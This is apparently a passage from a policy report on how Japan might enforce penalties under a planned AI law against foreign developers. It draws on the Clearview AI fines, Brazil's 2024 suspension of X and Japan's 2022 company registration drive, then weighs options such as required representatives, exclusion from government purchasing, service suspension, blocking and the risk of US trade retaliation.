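Clearview AI, an American company, sells a facial recognition service built on billions of photographs that it copied from the internet. Privacy regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022. France added 5.2 million euros in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024. The fines total almost 96 million euros, more than 100 times Japan's reported cap. None of the regulators appears to have collected anything. Clearview says it has no place of business in the EU, and it called the Dutch decision unenforceable.

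Clearview also contested jurisdiction in Britain, where the privacy regulator fined it about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, reasoning that British data protection law did not cover the case because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. By then, the dispute had lasted more than three years without getting past the question of jurisdiction.

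Since Clearview has little to lose in Europe, regulators and campaigners there have begun to pursue its managers. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who may want to travel to Europe even if the company does no business there.

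Brazil had much more leverage over X. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over court orders to block user accounts. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Court told X to name a legal representative and suspended the platform nationwide on 30 August when it did not. The court also took 18.35 million reais from the bank accounts of X and Starlink, a satellite internet business that Elon Musk also controls. X then blocked the user accounts, named a representative and settled fines totalling 28.6 million reais, about $5.2 million. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October.

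Those fines were about eight times Japan's reported cap, but as in the later dispute over Grok, access to the market probably mattered more to X. The suspension also hurt Brazilians. More than 20 million people lost the service for over five weeks, and anyone who reached it through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, risked a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Starlink's involvement was also controversial because it had not broken the orders itself.

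### Japan's registration drive of 2022

Japan has persuaded large foreign technology companies to accept a legal duty backed by a small fine. Japan's Companies Act requires foreign companies that do continuing business in the country to register and appoint representatives, at least one of whom must live there. Many internet companies had ignored this requirement for years. In March 2022, the Ministry of Justice and the communications ministry asked 48 foreign companies to register. The maximum fine for not registering was 1 million yen, a hundredth of the reported AI cap.

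Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that registered that year. The Ministry of Justice referred seven others to the Tokyo District Court for a fine. The drive supports the view that large developers will comply with a clear and inexpensive demand even when the penalty is trivial, but it is weak evidence of whether they would comply with an order to suspend a product.

Registration would also remove two of the obstacles to prosecution. A registered representative has authority over all legal matters concerning the company's business in Japan, so they could accept an indictment and arrange for someone to appear at the trial.

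Japan's telecommunications and platform laws require less. Since April 2021, foreign telecommunications providers have had to name a representative or agent in Japan when they notify the government of their services, and the government can publish the names of companies that break the law. The Information Distribution Platform Act also requires foreign platforms to name somebody in Japan. In April 2025 the communications ministry designated Google, Meta, TikTok, X and the Japanese company LY Corporation under that act. An agent who only receives notices would let the government deliver an order under the AI law, but might have no authority to defend the company in court.

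### What could back up the fine

The draft framework does not mention a domestic representative, exclusion from government purchasing or a power to block services. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, Kyodo and Faisal do not mention them in their accounts of the November outline either.

| Measure | In the Japanese plan? | Main weakness | Cost to Japanese users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required representative | Not mentioned | A company with nothing in Japan may ignore the duty | Very small, unless minor foreign services leave |
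| Exclusion from government purchasing | Not mentioned | No effect on a company without government customers | Civil servants lose a product; others keep it |
| Order telling the provider to suspend its service | Perhaps, if the bill counts suspension as a safety measure | The provider can disobey | Loss of the service while the order lasts |
| Blocking by network operators or app stores | Not mentioned | Users can get around it | Loss of the service, possibly with no warning |

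Requiring developers to appoint a representative is the easiest of these options, and South Korea already does so. The Diet could copy the wording of Japan's platform law or insist on full registration under the Companies Act, which would be more useful in a criminal case. It should be careful about making the representative personally liable for the developer's decisions. X said it closed its Brazilian office because Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative there, and a developer with only a few employees in Tokyo could do the same.

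Exclusion from government purchasing would also do the public little harm. OpenAI would have something to lose, because it announced in October 2025 that it would work with Japan's Digital Agency on Gennai, the agency's AI platform for civil servants. DeepSeek would have less to lose, because the agency cautioned ministries about using its service in February 2025. Ministries already suspend companies from bidding after serious misconduct, so this measure might need little new law. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which binds Japan and the United States, allows exclusion after a final judgment for a serious offence. The legal basis for excluding a company before a conviction would be less certain.

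Suspension is the strongest measure and the hardest on users. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered, and more people in Italy used tools to get around blocks. Companies have since built AI into far more of their software, so a Japanese suspension could disrupt banks and hospitals as well as individual users. Officials could reduce the damage by ordering the provider to switch off one function or stop accepting new customers.

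If the provider refused to comply, Japan would need network operators or app stores to block its service. Blocking a site may conflict with the constitution's protection of the secrecy of communications, because operators have to check where their customers' traffic is going. In 2018 the government urged operators to block three websites that carried pirated manga. A panel of experts then failed to agree on a law to authorise blocking, and the government shelved the idea. The case for blocking a service that helps people make biological weapons is much stronger than the case for blocking a manga site, but officials could not safely rely on improvising the legal power to do so in an emergency.

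Ofcom already has a power of this kind, but it needs a court order to use it. Griffiths explained that it can seek one only while a service is still breaking its duties, so a site that adds age checks can leave its fine unpaid without risking a block. Ofcom would like Parliament to allow blocking for non-payment alone. That would make sense for a small pornography site but not for a major AI service. Blocking a service with millions of users for a month over an unpaid fine of 100 million yen would hurt those users far more than the unpaid fine would hurt the state. Blocking is easier to justify if the provider is still defying a safety order and people remain in danger.

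### American objections to foreign penalties

In February 2025, Donald Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries that impose unfair taxes, fines or rules on American technology companies. In August, he also threatened to limit exports of American chips to such countries. After the EU fined Google 2.95 billion euros in September, he threatened a trade investigation. The EU fined X 120 million euros in December, and later that month the United States barred the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from entering the country.

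In July 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Moraes and an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly because of Brazilian court orders against American platforms such as X. It lifted the sanctions in December. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind the tariff did not authorise tariffs, but the president can still use other trade laws to impose them.

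Tsai quotes Byrne on two proposals in Congress, the GRANITE Act, which was before both houses in October 2026, and the HOMEFRONT Act, a House bill. Either would remove the immunity of foreign agencies that Byrne calls censors and let the Americans they target sue them in American courts. Supporters might try to apply such a law to a Japanese order requiring a chatbot to refuse certain questions. US courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech, but a developer would have a weak test case if the answers were instructions for attacking a hospital.

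Accounts of Japan's AI plan mention no public American objection. An objection is less likely because the plan would apply equally to Chinese and Japanese providers, concerns cyberattacks and weapons more than opinions or market share, and has a lower reported cap than California's. American companies have also accepted a stricter Japanese law, the smartphone software law. Apple, for example, opened iPhones in Japan to rival app stores to comply with it.

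Japan still has reasons to be cautious, because it depends heavily on exports to the United States. In October 2025 the two governments signed a technology agreement in which they promised to cooperate on AI policies that favour innovation. Two months later the United States suspended a similar agreement with Britain, partly because of British digital rules. The United States is unlikely to start a trade dispute over a fine of 100 million yen, but it could well start one over a fine based on worldwide turnover or a block on ChatGPT. American pressure is therefore a stronger argument against those measures than against a moderate increase in the cap.

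### Whether only Japanese companies would bear the burden

Working group members warned in October that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only domestic companies, and SB Intuitions later raised the same concern. A Japanese provider could not refuse an inspector at its headquarters or stay away from its trial, so it would have to plan for the full penalty.

The problem is limited for now, because few Japanese companies build models powerful enough to qualify, and the American developers that compete with them have offices and paying customers in Japan. The disadvantage is greatest against a provider like DeepSeek. A Japanese company that sold a service based on a DeepSeek model might have to test it, add filters and report incidents, while DeepSeek offered the same model to the same customers through its own app without doing any of this.

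The Diet could reduce that disadvantage by requiring foreign providers to register and barring any that disobey from government contracts. It could also exempt Japanese hosts so that they compete on equal terms. But if the hosts were exempt and DeepSeek ignored Japan's orders, no one within reach of a Japanese court would be responsible for making DeepSeek's model safe.
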